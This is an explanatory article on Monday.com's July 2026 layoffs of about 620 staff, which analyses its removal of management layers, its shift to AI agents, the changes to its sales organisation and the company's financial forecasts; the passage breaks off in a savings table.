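# Monday.com's removal of management layers in its July 2026 AI restructuring

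## The company and its decision of 22 July 2026

Monday.com is an Israeli software company that sells tools for organising work, such as task lists, project schedules, sales records and support tickets. On 22 July 2026 it announced it would cut about 620 jobs, roughly 20% of its workforce, and reorganise the remaining staff into fewer management layers and smaller, more autonomous teams. Its two chief executives told employees that AI had changed what the company sells and the organisation they had built around the older product no longer fitted. They denied that they were cutting costs or replacing people with AI.

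Roy Mann and Eran Zinman founded Monday.com in 2012 and still run it together. According to *Form 20-F* (2026), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company began as DaPulse Labs, launched its platform in 2014 and took its present name in December 2017. It listed on Nasdaq in June 2021, at a valuation of $6.8 billion according to Ynetnews' *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce in AI overhaul*. Its head office is in Tel Aviv.

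Monday.com's original product is project management software. Users build a "board", a table in which each row is an item of work and each column records a detail such as who is responsible, when it is due or how far along it is. They can view a board as a calendar or timeline, combine boards in a dashboard, and automate small, fixed steps, such as notifying a colleague when a task's status changes. Boards can also track sales leads and customer complaints, and the company used that flexibility to expand beyond project management. It now sells monday CRM to sales teams, monday service to support desks and monday dev to software developers, and in 2025 it added monday campaigns for marketing. Project management still brings in most of the revenue. At the end of 2025 the company counted more than 250,000 customers.

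### Managing work and doing it

The founders describe their change of strategy as a move from "managing work" to "doing the work". On an ordinary board, for example, a marketing manager who needs a landing page (the web page a person reaches after clicking an advertisement) adds a row for it, assigns a writer and a designer, sets a deadline and watches the status column. The software keeps everybody informed, but people still write the brief, build the page and check it against the company's brand rules.

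In the newer version, AI agents take over most of those steps. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* (Todorova, 2026) describes the process for one such page from start to finish. The marketer and a content lead set out the goal, audience, key message and channels on the board item. One agent turns their notes into a structured brief. Another takes the approved brief and generates a new variant of an existing landing page. A "Brand Reviewer" agent then checks the page against legal standards and the company's brand rules, and refers doubtful points to a person. The marketing manager only has to decide whether to publish the page or have it reworked.

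Todorova was writing for Anthropic, whose Claude models run these agents, so the example is a seller's illustration and doesn't show how many customers work this way. Her only usage figure, more than 5 million interactions with agents since May 2026, counts every kind of use together, from producing a finished page to asking a passing question.

### Layers, spans and flattening

The July announcement also concerned managers. A management layer is one level of managers between the chief executive and individual contributors, the staff who manage nobody. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Flattening means reducing the number of management layers, usually by widening spans of control.

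A hypothetical software firm has 85 people. Sixty-four are individual contributors (programmers, designers and salespeople). They work in groups of four, each under one of 16 team leaders. The team leaders report in fours to four directors, who report to the chief executive. The firm has two management layers, and every manager has a span of four. A programmer who needs the chief executive's approval has to go through a team leader and then a director.

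Now the chief executive flattens the firm by cutting the number of managers from 20 to eight, all of whom report directly to the chief executive. Each manager has eight individual contributors, so all 64 contributors remain. Spans have doubled from four to eight, and with only one management layer left, the programmer's request passes through one manager on its way up instead of two. Twelve management posts have gone, but the people who held them need not leave, since some may go back to programming or selling.

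If every manager has the same span *s*, a firm with *L* management layers has room for *s* to the power (*L* + 1) individual contributors. A firm with 64 individual contributors therefore needs two layers with a span of four, but only one with a span of eight.

A company can cut jobs without removing management layers. The chief executive of the imaginary firm could instead close one director's whole department and dismiss 21 people, a quarter of the staff, and every remaining programmer would still sit two layers below the top. Monday.com's cut of 620 jobs, or 20%, implies a workforce of about 3,100. A workforce that size would need four layers at a uniform span of five and three at a span of eight, and both numbers would stay the same after a 20% cut. Real organisations are never this regular, but readers can still infer very little about layers from a headcount figure alone. Monday.com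 gave a headcount figure and promised "fewer" layers. Press accounts of the announcement don't give the number of layers before or after the cut, or any spans.

An autonomous team here means one that can decide on and carry out its work without approval from several levels above it. Removing management layers does not guarantee this autonomy, because a chief executive can remove the directors and still keep every approval for himself.

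### From autumn 2025 to the relaunch

In their July letter the founders dated the change of vision to "the past nine months", which suggests it began around October 2025. The company had already been adding AI to its product for some time. In May 2025 it held an internal "AI month", four weeks in which staff across the company shipped AI features. Customers adopted them, but Orly Stern Izhaki, a vice-president of product, told Todorova that her colleagues had been making "AI dust", features that summarised text or sorted information without changing the product's basic purpose.

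By September 2025 Zinman was presenting a more ambitious vision. At the Elevate conference he told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI could help customers "deliver the work, not just manage it", and called this the company's big announcement. Mann has given a later date for the shift. When the company unveiled a venture fund for AI start-ups in June 2026, Ynetnews reported that he placed it about six months earlier, which would be around the turn of the year. The change was probably gradual, but the conference remarks fit the nine months given in the letter better than Mann's six.

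Monday.com called itself "the AI work platform" before it released the rebuilt product of that name. The description appears in *monday.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Results* (2026), a press release of 9 February, and in the company's annual report in March. The relaunch on 6 May introduced AI Work Platform, the rebuilt product, in which people and AI agents work in one workspace. According to SiliconANGLE's *Monday.com relaunches as an AI work platform with native agents* (2026), the agents were available to every customer from that day without any setup, and could draft marketing campaigns, qualify sales leads, sort support tickets, generate reports and handle budget approvals, all under human supervision. Mann said the company had helped teams manage work for over a decade, and "now we are in the business of getting it done."

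The founders were willing to change even how new customers begin using the product. New customers had always started on a board, which made the software easy to grasp, but they now start with an agent. Get the Shift's *monday com just changed who can buy a seat*, a newsletter piece drawing on an interview with Mann, called this the hardest decision he had made since the stock market listing.

The founders were preparing staff for upheaval, partly in public. On the company's podcast, *Startup for Startup*, Zinman talked about giving up a successful strategy and leading about 3,000 employees through a change whose outcome nobody could yet predict.

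### The filing and the letter

The company announced the cuts on Wednesday 22 July 2026. It told investors in a Form 6-K, which foreign companies listed in the United States use to report news between annual reports. Mann and Zinman told staff in a letter, and Zinman posted a version of it on LinkedIn.

*'Painful Decision'* (Kovar, 2026), an article in the trade magazine CRN, and UC Today both date Monday.com's filing to 22 July. Benzinga (2026), reporting the same day, says the company made the announcement on Wednesday. The Next Web's *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce* mistakenly dates the filing to Tuesday, which would be 21 July.

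In the filing, the company described a restructuring plan to align its organisation with its focus on the AI Work Platform. The plan included cutting approximately 20% of the workforce and was intended to support a "leaner, more focused operating model" while monday.com continued to invest in AI. The company also expected to keep hiring in "key strategic areas" throughout 2026, so its workforce would not necessarily be a fifth smaller at the end of the year. It put the cost of the restructuring at $45 million to $55 million and, as The Next Web reported, expected most of the charges to fall in the second half of 2026.

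The passage that Kovar quotes from the filing contains nothing about management layers, and "leaner" might mean flatter or just smaller. The company announced the flattening in the founders' letter and in its statement to the press. In the letter, the founders described a flatter organisation with fewer management layers, more autonomous teams with greater authority to act, and a new go-to-market model, meaning a new way of organising marketing, sales and customer support. They gave the most practical detail about the go-to-market model. Staff would work more closely with customers and spend more time on their premises, and the company would create some new roles and change existing ones. The Jerusalem Post's *monday.com to cut 20% of global workforce* adds that the model has to serve both existing customers, whom the company wants to guide towards AI at a pace that suits them, and new customers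 who adopt the AI products from their first day.

The founders called the cuts the most painful decision they had made since starting the company. CTech's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce as it restructures for the AI era* quotes at length from the letter and from a Q&A sent to employees with it. In the Q&A, management repeated that neither cost nor AI efficiency was the reason for the decision and promised to reinvest "the vast majority of the savings".

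Most reports put the number of layoffs at about 620, but some early ones gave 630. Globes' *monday.com to lay off 630, as it adapts to AI* (2026), published at 12:41 Israeli time on 22 July, gave 630 in its headline, its text and its quotation from the letter. The corrected version, *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI*, has 620 in the headline and text but still has 630 in the quoted letter. Two days after the first version, the Ukrainian-language article *Monday.com звільняє сотні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) still gave 630.

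The timestamps suggest that the company did not revise its figure from 630 to 620 during the day. *קיצוצי ענק במאנדיי* (אורבך, 2026), a Hebrew report on the news site Ynet, gave 620 at 11:10 Israeli time, an hour and a half before Globes published 630. Translation may have played a part. Kovar quotes Zinman's English post as "We made it. We own it," while Globes has "We have done it. We are the owners," which reads like Hebrew translated back into English. Globes was probably working from a Hebrew text of the letter, and the 630 may have come from there. Nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

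The figure of 620 is better supported than 630. Kovar took it from Zinman's own post, and CTech, also reporting on the letter, gave the same number. CTech was still using "roughly 620" in August, after the company's second-quarter results. The reported percentage is consistent with either figure, because both round to a fifth of a workforce of this size.

By 9 November, when the company published its third-quarter results, the founders were now warning investors that they expected the move to AI to bring operational challenges in the near term (חביב ולדהורן, 2026, *מאנדיי עקפה את הצפי, המנכ"לים מזכירים*, Globes).

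## Which jobs were cut and which were added

Monday.com employed 3,169 people at the end of June 2026, three weeks before it announced the cuts. The figure comes from LSEG's *Q2 2026 monday.com Ltd. Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a 10 August call between executives and analysts. Removing 620 jobs would leave about 2,550. The company and the press have given a split between Israel and the rest of the world and a rough description of the cuts in sales, but no figures for managers.

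### Israel and the foreign offices

About 350 of the 620 jobs, or 56%, were in Israel. Globes's English report describes the 350 as half of the staff at the development centre on Yitzhak Sadeh Street in Tel Aviv, which would mean the site had about 700 employees before the cuts.

The English report's claim that half of the people at the site were dismissed is probably a translation error. Globes' own Hebrew report from the same morning, *פיטורים נרחבים במאנדיי* (גלעד, 2026), also gives about 350 for Israel, but its headline says that more than half of the people dismissed worked in Israel. *ההחלטה הכואבת ביותר* (2026), in the newspaper Maariv, cites estimates that about half of those dismissed were in Israel. Israel National News reported that most of the 350 worked in the Tel Aviv offices. The site is also more than a development centre, since *Form 20-F* lists its address, 6 Yitzhak Sadeh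 Street, as the head office.

Globes published its Hebrew report, which gave the total as 630, at 10:58, twelve minutes before Ynet published a total of 620. The company may therefore have corrected its own number that morning. The Israeli share is 56% with either total.

The other 270 or so people worked outside Israel. Neither Globes nor Israel National News breaks that number down by country. Kovar mentions a North American headquarters in New York but doesn't say how many jobs were lost there.

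The total of 350 jobs cut in Israel is not enough to work out how many belonged to engineers. Mann said on the August call that most research and development staff work in Israel, but the company also has commercial staff in Tel Aviv. *User Retention Lead, monday Service*, a job advertisement that came down in March 2026, was for a customer retention post there.

The company offered departing employees financial assistance, continued medical cover, emotional support and accelerated vesting, which lets them own promised shares sooner. The Jerusalem Post reported that the founders were also contacting other technology companies with vacancies on behalf of those employees.

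### Sales, and the silence about other departments

Mann said the company had made the cuts "across almost all departments", according to CTech's *Monday is doing almost everything right. Wall Street still isn’t convinced*. He did not say which departments had no cuts or how many jobs any of the others lost.

On the August call, Piper Sandler analyst Billy Fitzsimmons asked which roles the company had cut most in each main expense category, and which parts of the business it was protecting. Casey George, the chief revenue officer, answered only for the sales organisation, which he runs. His answers to Fitzsimmons and to an earlier questioner are the most specific account of the cuts that any executive gave on the call.

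George said he had flattened the organisation and concentrated the other cuts on staff who sell "down-market", meaning to smaller customers, and staff who don't carry a quota. A quota is the amount of business a salesperson has to bring in over a set period. Sales departments also employ people without quotas, for example to prepare demonstrations, train colleagues or analyse sales figures, but George did not list which of these jobs went. Non-quota staff don't necessarily include sales managers, because many companies give them a quota for their whole team.

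His reason for cutting down-market jobs was that selling to small customers is inefficient. A salesperson may spend days winning a customer who then buys only a handful of subscriptions. George wants the company's partners, outside firms that sell its software, to do more of this work. So people will still do at least some of the selling, but they will work for other companies. This is more consistent with the founders' denial that they were replacing staff with AI than with their broader explanation that AI had made the old organisation obsolete.

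The share of revenue that large customers bring in explains much of George's preference for them. CTech reports that 2,019 customers each brought in more than $100,000 of annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions in force. They made up less than 1% of the company's customers, who number at least 250,000, but accounted for 30% of its ARR, up from 26% a year earlier.

Executives appeared to disagree about whether the sales force for these large customers would grow. George said he expected headcount there to rise over the year, and he confirmed this when Fitzsimmons asked again. A few minutes later, Matthew Bullock of Bank of America asked whether the number of enterprise sales representatives would keep growing by more than 20%. Zinman replied, "Overall, we expect it to be flat." He may have meant the growth rate, the number of representatives or the sales force as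 a whole. George's answer was clearer, and he runs the department, but it remains unclear how many of these jobs the company is adding.

On research and development, Zinman said only that the company would keep investing heavily but did not expect spending to rise much further. The company could do that and still dismiss programmers, particularly if it spends more on AI models or on the engineers who stay. Nobody on the call described the cuts in marketing, customer support or customer success (the staff who help existing customers get value from the product and renew).

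### The new go-to-market model

In July the founders promised closer contact with customers, and in August they gave that work a job title, forward deployed engineer. A forward deployed engineer is a technical employee who works with a customer to install and adapt the product. According to CTech, those at monday.com help a customer identify a problem, build a solution on the AI Work Platform and put AI agents to work on it.

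If an insurer wanted an AI agent to sort incoming complaints, under the older model a salesperson would sell the subscriptions and the insurer's own staff would set up the boards. A forward deployed engineer would instead start by watching how the complaints team works. They would then connect the agent to the insurer's records, decide with the team which complaints a person must still read, and test the agent on old cases before it handles new ones. Much of this requires access to the customer's systems and staff, which is why the founders want more people on site.

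Zinman said many customers want to adopt AI but don't know how. Mark Schappel of Loop Capital asked whether the engineers would install the software, help to sell it or form part of the product. Zinman described installation work, then said he expected larger contracts, deeper relationships and access to more senior buyers. The job therefore seems to combine technical and commercial work, and engineers who solve a customer's problem may also be well placed to suggest further purchases.

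The team was still small in August, when Zinman spoke of "a few initial successes". He said the company was building it and planned to expand it significantly, but gave no headcount or target. George had said the company already had a forward deployed engineer model and would now accelerate it. Neither said how many of the posts would go to existing employees and how many to outside recruits.

It is less clear how much has changed for the rest of the sales force. Zinman called the use of these engineers "a very strategic change". George described the work with large customers as a continuation of the past year's policy "with some acceleration", and said his salespeople were already fairly fluent in the company's AI products and needed no big training programme. Eliran Glazer, the chief financial officer, agreed with an analyst who suggested that the way the company sells had not changed and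 that the risk was general disruption. These statements are compatible if experienced enterprise salespeople keep much the same job and can now call on an engineer. They are harder to reconcile with the letter's description of a new go-to-market model, unless most of what is new is the engineers and the handover of small customers to partners.

UC Today's *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce* (2026) advises customers to check whether they keep their named account teams, whether monday.com still handles urgent problems as quickly, and whether the promised help with installation arrives. It also recommends getting the level of support in writing before renewing a contract. This advice is sensible because smaller customers could easily lose a familiar contact without gaining an engineer.

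### Separate teams for CRM and service

The company also reorganised around two products, monday CRM and monday service. Each will have its own product development, go-to-market model and investment plan. Zinman said he wanted the teams behind the two products to depend less on other teams and move faster.

In a shared organisation, a developer who wants to add an AI agent to the service product may need a change from a group that also works on CRM and project management, and has to wait until that group has time. A dedicated team can make the change itself, but two products may then need two sets of specialists where one set served both.

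The separation had partly begun before July. The retention post in Tel Aviv was already specific to monday service, so at least some commercial staff were working on a single product by March. Zinman did not say on the call how many people had moved into the two groups or who would lead them. A product with its own developers and salespeople usually needs somebody in charge of both, so the company could create new management posts at the top of these groups while removing others further down.

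Of the other products, project management has become what Zinman calls "the AI workspace for teams", while monday dev has had less attention. Zinman said the way developers work had changed a great deal over the past year and the company was rethinking its strategy for monday dev, but would keep selling and supporting it. He did not say whether the monday dev team had lost more people than the others.

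### Hiring after July

Monday.com promised in its July filing to keep hiring in "key strategic areas", and executives have since identified two of them: forward deployed engineers and salespeople for medium-sized and large customers. UC Today describes the roles more loosely as AI-focused. No executive said on the August call how many vacancies there were.

Glazer's forecast limits how many engineers and enterprise salespeople the company can add. He told analysts that headcount at the end of 2026 would be approximately 20% lower, and in a later answer he gave the end of 2025 as the point of comparison. (The transcript has "ad count" there, almost certainly a mishearing of "headcount".) The company had 3,211 employees at the end of March, and The Information reports that headcount grew 1.8% in the first quarter. The company therefore began the year with about 3,150 people and expects to end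 it with about 2,520, slightly below the 2,550 left after subtracting the July cuts from the June total. The forecast is too approximate for that gap to mean much, but it leaves room for hardly any hiring beyond replacing people who resign, so the new hires will change the mix of staff far more than the size of the company.

The company had been lowering its hiring plans for months. The Information reports that in autumn 2025 Monday.com was talking about expanding its workforce by 20% in 2026. In February it cut the planned growth to a mid-teens percentage, and with its first-quarter results it said headcount would stay "largely flat", citing productivity gains from AI. Between April and June the workforce shrank by 42 employees.

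Under the autumn plan, the company would have had nearly 3,800 employees by the end of 2026, about 1,250 more than it now expects. The 620 dismissals account for about half of that difference. Most of the rest is jobs that the company planned but never filled, which layoff counts don't include.

### What happened to the managers

On the August call, Monday.com gave no figures for managers, management layers or spans of control before or after the restructuring. Mann again spoke of "fewer management layers", and Zinman said that reducing them was part of the purpose of the cuts. When Steven Enders of Citi asked how the "new management structure" would affect the newer products, Zinman talked about autonomy and speed but did not describe the structure. Only George linked the change to a particular department, saying he had flattened the organisation, but he did not say how many managers he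 had removed or at which level.

Counting the word "manager" in the profiles of departing employees would probably give far too high a figure for the number of managers cut. *Team Manager, Customer Success*, an advertisement from before the July cut, sought somebody to lead and develop a team of "high-touch Customer Success Managers", who give selected customers close personal attention. The team manager supervises employees, while the customer success managers look after customers and are individual contributors unless they have staff of their own.

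Some of the people laid off were probably managers, since Mann said the layoffs were meant to reduce management layers, according to CTech. He didn't say how many managers were dismissed. Others may have become individual contributors or taken over larger teams, but there is less evidence for this. The founders wrote in their letter that some existing roles would change, which could include managers going back to selling or programming, but neither the letter nor the call mentions anyone who did.

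There is no direct evidence that managers took on larger teams either, but arithmetic makes it likely. If monday.com's 3,169 employees had been organised under four management layers, with every manager having the same number of direct reports, each would have had about 4.8. Removing one layer and 620 people would raise that to about 6.8. The real company is certainly less regular and may never have had four layers, but a firm that loses a whole layer and only a fifth of its staff has to give some managers more direct reports.

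The founders also promised smaller teams, which seems to conflict with having fewer managers. Both are possible if teams share a manager. For example, someone with seven direct reports could run one team of three and another of four. On the call, executives did not say whether they had organised teams this way.

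## How the company says AI changes its teams and reporting lines

Mann and Zinman have never set out their case for a flatter company as a single argument. Pieced together from the July letter, the company's press statements and the August call, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is changing what customers expect from software.
2. Monday.com therefore has to sell a product that does work as well as organising it.
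3. Building and selling such a product takes speed and close contact with customers.
4. The old organisation was too slow.
5. So management layers have to go, and small teams have to run whole projects themselves.

In the letter that CTech quotes, the founders wrote that without a fundamental change in how they operated, "we will not be able to compete and win that market." They supported the early steps of their argument with sales figures and the complaint about slowness with a description of life inside the company, but they mostly asserted the last step without support.

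### What customers want

In a press statement quoted by Ynetnews, the company said that AI was "fundamentally changing customers' expectations of software". Its best evidence came in August, when Zinman told analysts that annual recurring revenue (ARR) from AI products had doubled between the first and second quarters and made up 17% of the growth in total ARR. Since May, new customers had also been paying for AI credits, which agents use as they work, on top of the usual charge per user. Mann said on the August call that customers were using up the credits in their plans and buying more.

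Some customers will pay for AI, but it is harder to tell how many want software that does the work for them. On the 11 May earnings call, Zinman said AI revenue up to then had come from older features, because the agents had been on sale for only about a week (*Q1 2026 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). When Elizabeth Porter of Morgan Stanley asked in August which products were behind the growth, he talked about deeper use and didn't break the figure down. AI revenue is also small. Taylor McGinnis of UBS estimated it at about 1% of total ARR, and Zinman preferred to talk about its growth rate.

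In May, Jackson Ader of KeyBanc asked whether customers were already buying fewer seats or whether monday.com was changing its pricing because it expected them to. George replied that he had seen no fall in demand for seats. By that account, the new strategy relied on a prediction of what customers would want later, and the AI sales figures are an early sign that it may succeed.

*לחלק מהחברות אין זכות קיום יותר* (שחף, 2026), a Hebrew article on Ynet, gives a gloomier account of the same change. It attributes the layoffs to AI tools that reduce the number of users a customer needs, which hurts any company that charges per user, and it names Salesforce, Wix and Adobe as companies hurt earlier. Either account could lead a company to build AI agents, but the consequences for staff differ, because a company pursuing a new market mainly needs to move quickly, while one whose old revenue is under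 threat also needs to spend less. The founders insist they are pursuing a new market.

### Closeness and speed

The case for working closely with customers is fairly good. George and Zinman both said in August that customers were asking for help with AI. Tyler Manee, who runs Ability Ops, a 13-person firm that sets up monday.com's software for clients, agrees. He told Kovar that his staff can now produce a demonstration in an hour from the transcript of a client conversation. But he reckoned AI gets them only 80% of the way, because somebody still has to make adjustments and teach the client's team to use the result. Manee sells that help, so he has an interest in saying that customers need it. His account still supports hiring more people to work with customers, but it has little bearing on how many managers those people should have.

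The founders said less about why speed matters now. In May, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked about Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic products for writing software and handing over office tasks. Mann answered that many customers had bought Claude and monday.com had opened its platform to outside agents. A company has good reason to hurry when its customers can pick up a capable alternative this easily. But neither founder gave an example on either call of a customer or sale that monday.com had lost by being slow.

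### "Many months with multiple meetings"

According to CTech, management told employees in a written Q&A that in the old organisation, projects needing only days of effort often "took many months with multiple meetings and endless friction". Management added that this was nobody's fault and that everyone had found it frustrating.

This is an embarrassing admission for two founders who have run the company since 2012. The complaint carries some weight because they were writing to people who knew from experience whether it was true. But in the passages CTech quotes, management didn't name a project, say how many approvals were needed, or explain whether the meetings were with senior managers or with other teams. That last detail matters a great deal for the question of management layers.

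Ten weeks earlier, on the May call, Mann had told investors that since 2025 AI had raised output per developer by 32% and cut the time it took to bring products to market by 38%. He described "a team that ships more and breaks less", but didn't explain how the company measured any of this. These gains and the later account of a few days' work taking months could both be true. A company can speed up on average while projects that need several departments stay stuck, and a very slow process can still be slow after a 38% improvement. But investors who heard only the May call would have been unlikely to guess that there were such delays.

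The old organisation also built the AI Work Platform, about seven months after the founders say their vision began to change. Its engineers could evidently move fast when their leaders wanted them to. Built In's *monday.com Innovation & Technology Culture*, an employer profile, describes a month in which the company paused its product plans and put 700 engineers on a single goal under a "strict zero-bureaucracy policy". If the company needed such a policy, it presumably had too much bureaucracy the rest of the time, which supports the complaint. The episode also suggests that leaders could suspend the usual procedures without dismissing the managers who ran them.

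### One product change in the old and new structures

An example makes it easier to see where months might go. This one is invented, including the waiting times.

A developer working on monday service wants its AI agent to reopen a closed support ticket when the customer writes in again. The programming takes three days, but in the old structure the whole process takes more than 12 weeks. She first waits a week for her team leader's next planning meeting. The agent needs permission to alter closed tickets, and a different group controls the permissions code, so her director has to reach an agreement with that group's director, which takes two weeks. The request then sits in the other group's queue for five weeks. The pricing department takes another three weeks to decide how many credits the new action should cost, and a security reviewer needs a week to check it.

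In the new structure, the developer belongs to a team of six that runs this part of monday service. One colleague understands the permissions code and is allowed to change it. Another can set the credit price within limits the company has already set. They agree to the change the same morning she suggests it. The security review still takes a week, and the feature is ready in less than two weeks.

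Removing the directors accounts for little of this improvement. If the company had dismissed them and changed nothing else, the developer would have saved two weeks at most, and somebody would still have had to negotiate with the other group. She no longer spends eight weeks waiting for the other group and the pricing department because her team now has the right people and the authority to set a price. The company could have made both of those changes without removing any directors.

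The result depends on the numbers, and removing directors would help much more if, for example, they were the ones delaying pricing decisions. Management's complaint about meetings and friction could mean that requests have to travel up and down the hierarchy or that groups have to wait for each other, and only the first is directly a problem of layers.

On a call in August, co-founder Mann promised fewer layers and smaller teams with "real decision-making authority". His co-founder Zinman wanted to cut dependencies between teams, and presented the separation of CRM and service as part of the same effort to remove "the complexity that was slowing us down". Zinman also said that teams already felt faster, but he was speaking 19 days after the company announced the cuts, which is too soon to tell. On the same call, Glazer warned of a short-term impact from the restructuring and said he had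 allowed for it in the revenue forecast. CTech reports that Mann gave a similar warning, saying that such extensive cuts were affecting the company's operations.

### Three claims about AI

Press coverage of the layoffs tends to run together three claims about AI, and the company takes a different position on each:

- AI replaced the people it dismissed. The company denies this.
- A company selling an AI product needs a different organisation. This is the founders' main explanation for the cuts.
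- AI tools inside the company let it grow with less hiring. Management has said this repeatedly, and did so before the layoffs.

The Next Web reports the company's denial and then asks whether announcements like this one are AI-washing, which means attributing to AI a job cut made for other reasons. Monday.com did not say AI had taken over the work of the people it dismissed, so the accusation can apply only to the second claim, that the new product required this reorganisation.

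Management wrote that the decision "was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI" and that its purpose was to adapt the company to its new vision. This denial covers only the company's motive, so AI may still be doing some of the work of people who left. Outsiders can't check without knowing which jobs were cut and who or what does them now. George's account of the sales cuts suggests that partners are at least part of the replacement there, but nobody has given a similar account for other departments.

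The third claim has the best numerical support, from Mann's figures for developers. Management cited such gains in May when it stopped expanding the workforce. Martin Peers of The Information concluded from that decision that AI's effect on jobs may be easier to see in companies that cut back on hiring than in mass layoffs.

However, the same gain in productivity can lead a company to hire less or to dismiss people. Ten developers who each produce 32% more do the work that about 13 did before. The company can then produce about a third more software without hiring three more people, or the same amount with only seven or eight of the ten. The outcome depends on how much extra work it has for its staff. Management implies that there is plenty when it calls AI "an accelerator of our growth".

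That was easier to believe in May, with a flat headcount, than in July. The productivity gains make it more plausible that AI replaced some of the people who left, but they don't prove it. Mann gave figures only for developers, and none for sales, customer support or management. No executive has reported a jump in productivity between May and July that would explain the change from a flat headcount to a 20% cut.

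### Whether AI is a reason to remove managers

UC Today interprets the July cuts as applying the argument for the May relaunch to headcount. That is a fair summary of the founders' view, but the argument for the product does not by itself justify removing management layers, since a company can sell AI agents whether it has four layers or two.

The complaint about slow work doesn't depend on AI. CTech describes the problem as complexity that built up as the company expanded. In a statement quoted by Globes, the company said it aimed to "restore" clear ownership of projects, which implies that teams had lost it. This problem is common in growing companies, and monday.com, which had grown to 3,000 people, would have had the same reason to act if it still sold only boards. Manee made a similar point about his own firm, telling Kovar that it was less than four years old and hadn't had time to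 add many layers of hierarchy.

AI could still explain the urgency, because a three-month delay matters much more to a product whose competitors release new agents every few weeks than to one that changes once a year.

The AI tools that the company's own developers use are also a more specific link between AI and management layers. Suppose a feature takes four weeks to program and four weeks to get approved. If AI cuts the programming to two weeks, approval goes from half of the total time to two-thirds, and a process that people used to tolerate becomes the main cause of delay. This is probably the best argument that AI makes management layers a greater hindrance, and Mann's figures for developers would support it. The founders based their case on customers and the new market instead.

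The founders could also have argued that AI now does part of a manager's job. Many middle managers spend much of their time tracking work and writing reports, and monday.com sells software that does both. But the founders could hardly say this had made some managers unnecessary while denying that they had replaced people with AI.

Selling AI agents may create work for managers. An agent that changes customers' records will sometimes make mistakes, and someone has to answer for them and decide how much the agent can do on its own. Engineers who work at customers' offices are also harder to supervise than those in the company's own. The founders give a decent reason to speed up decisions, but their argument doesn't show that removing managers is the way to do it. They haven't said why they chose this over keeping the managers and requiring fewer approvals from them.

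### Zinman's statements in June

Zinman had been talking about upheaval since at least February, when Startup for Startup's *Version Update* (2026) first aired in Hebrew. According to the episode's description, the company had realised that its "previous frameworks required a fundamental shift". But it was still planning to expand its workforce at the time.

*מאנדיי התעקשו שאין צורך בפיטורים נרחבים* (וייזברג, 2026), a Hebrew analysis that Globes published on the day of the layoffs, reports that Zinman said in June that AI would only increase the company's headcount. He also rejected the approach to layoffs taken by Wix, an Israeli maker of website-building tools, and promised that monday.com was not replacing its staff. In the headline, Globes wrote that monday.com had insisted there was no need for extensive layoffs, and that suddenly everything changed.

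Wix had announced its own cuts in May. Its chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, confirmed in Ynetnews' *We had no choice* that about 1,000 employees, 20% of the workforce, would lose their jobs. He cited the shekel's strength against the dollar, restructuring around AI and the need to flatten management. Zinman rejected that approach, but less than two months later monday.com cut the same proportion of its staff and gave two of the same reasons.

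Zinman's promise not to replace staff is at least consistent with the company's denial in July. His forecast is much harder to defend. It already fit poorly with Glazer's guidance in May that headcount would stay flat, and the workforce was shrinking slightly in the quarter when Zinman spoke. He may have meant the longer term, in which case he could still be right. If his objection to Wix was about replacing people with AI, he can still claim that monday.com did something different, but if it was about mass layoffs, he reversed himself within weeks.

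In the July letter, the founders only hinted at what had changed, writing that "it became clear that changing our strategy and product is not enough" without saying when or how. The new strategy can't have been what changed, since by June it was about eight months old and the relaunched product had been on sale for a month. Perhaps the relaunch showed them how slowly their teams worked. Ynetnews' *Monday.com made its AI bet, now investors want their 'pound of flesh'* gives a less flattering explanation, that investors wanted immediate proof of discipline, including fewer employees and lower costs.

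The founders may also have been considering cuts when Zinman gave his assurances, because a company needs time to prepare 620 dismissals in several countries. CTech reports that monday.com recorded a restructuring charge of $21.4 million in the second quarter, which ended on 30 June, mainly for office space in Israel that it no longer needed after abandoning plans to expand its workforce. So the company seems to have given up on expansion at about the time Zinman was predicting it. This is weak evidence that anyone had already decided on layoffs, because it also fits the flat headcount announced in May.

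Neither founder explained the reversal on the August call, and no analyst asked about it. Mann said the change of strategy had "required us to change ourselves" and that he and his colleagues were certain they had made the right decision. *שיטת מאנדיי* (חביב ולדהורן וגלעד, 2026), published in Globes on 4 August, criticised the founders for a managerial "zigzag", for "excuses" about the AI era and for their earlier public promises not to lay people off.

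"Zigzag" is fair, because the company went from planning to grow its workforce by 20% to cutting it by 20% in less than a year. The evidence doesn't fully support "excuses", since the founders may sincerely believe that their new product needs a faster company. In late October, Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026) still described the layoffs as part of a strategy to reduce management layers and focus on AI products. The founders have not explained why, if that was always the reason, Zinman expected a larger workforce in June.

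## Whether the accounts support the company's explanation

In his July post, as quoted by Kovar, Zinman wrote, "Improving margins was not the purpose of this decision," and promised to reinvest most of the savings. The company's accounts can't establish the motive, but they give an idea of how much it saved and how much of that became profit. Based on the figures published so far, most of the 2026 savings seem to have gone to profit.

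### What the cuts cost

According to Kovar, the company expected to spend $30 million to $35 million on severance, benefits and related costs, and to take a charge of $30 million to $35 million for office space. It expected about $15 million in credits for share-based pay to offset part of the total, leaving the net $45 million to $55 million in the filing.

The severance comes to roughly $48,000 to $56,000 for each of the 620 people. The office charge is an impairment, which lowers the book value of space the company no longer expects to use. It doesn't end the lease, so the company may go on paying rent. The credits probably arise because departing employees give up shares they haven't yet earned, which lets the company reverse an expense it has already recorded.

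On the August call, Glazer put the saving at $100 million a year before any reinvestment. At that rate, the saving would cover the severance in about four months.

### The forecast of 22 July

On the day it announced the cuts, monday.com raised its forecast for 2026 adjusted operating margin from about 13% to about 15%, UC Today reported. Adjusted (non-GAAP) operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding items such as share-based pay and restructuring charges. The company left its revenue growth forecast at 19% to 20%.

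Two percentage points on revenue of $1.46 billion is about $29 million of extra profit. The table compares that with what 620 dismissals could save before the end of the year. The savings are only illustrative because they are based on assumed costs per employee, which leave out share-based pay. The three dates allow for different notice periods.

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Saved in a full year | Saved in 2026 if pay stops on 1 August | If pay stops on 1 September | If pay stops on 1 October |
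|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $74 million | $31 million | $25 million | $19 million |
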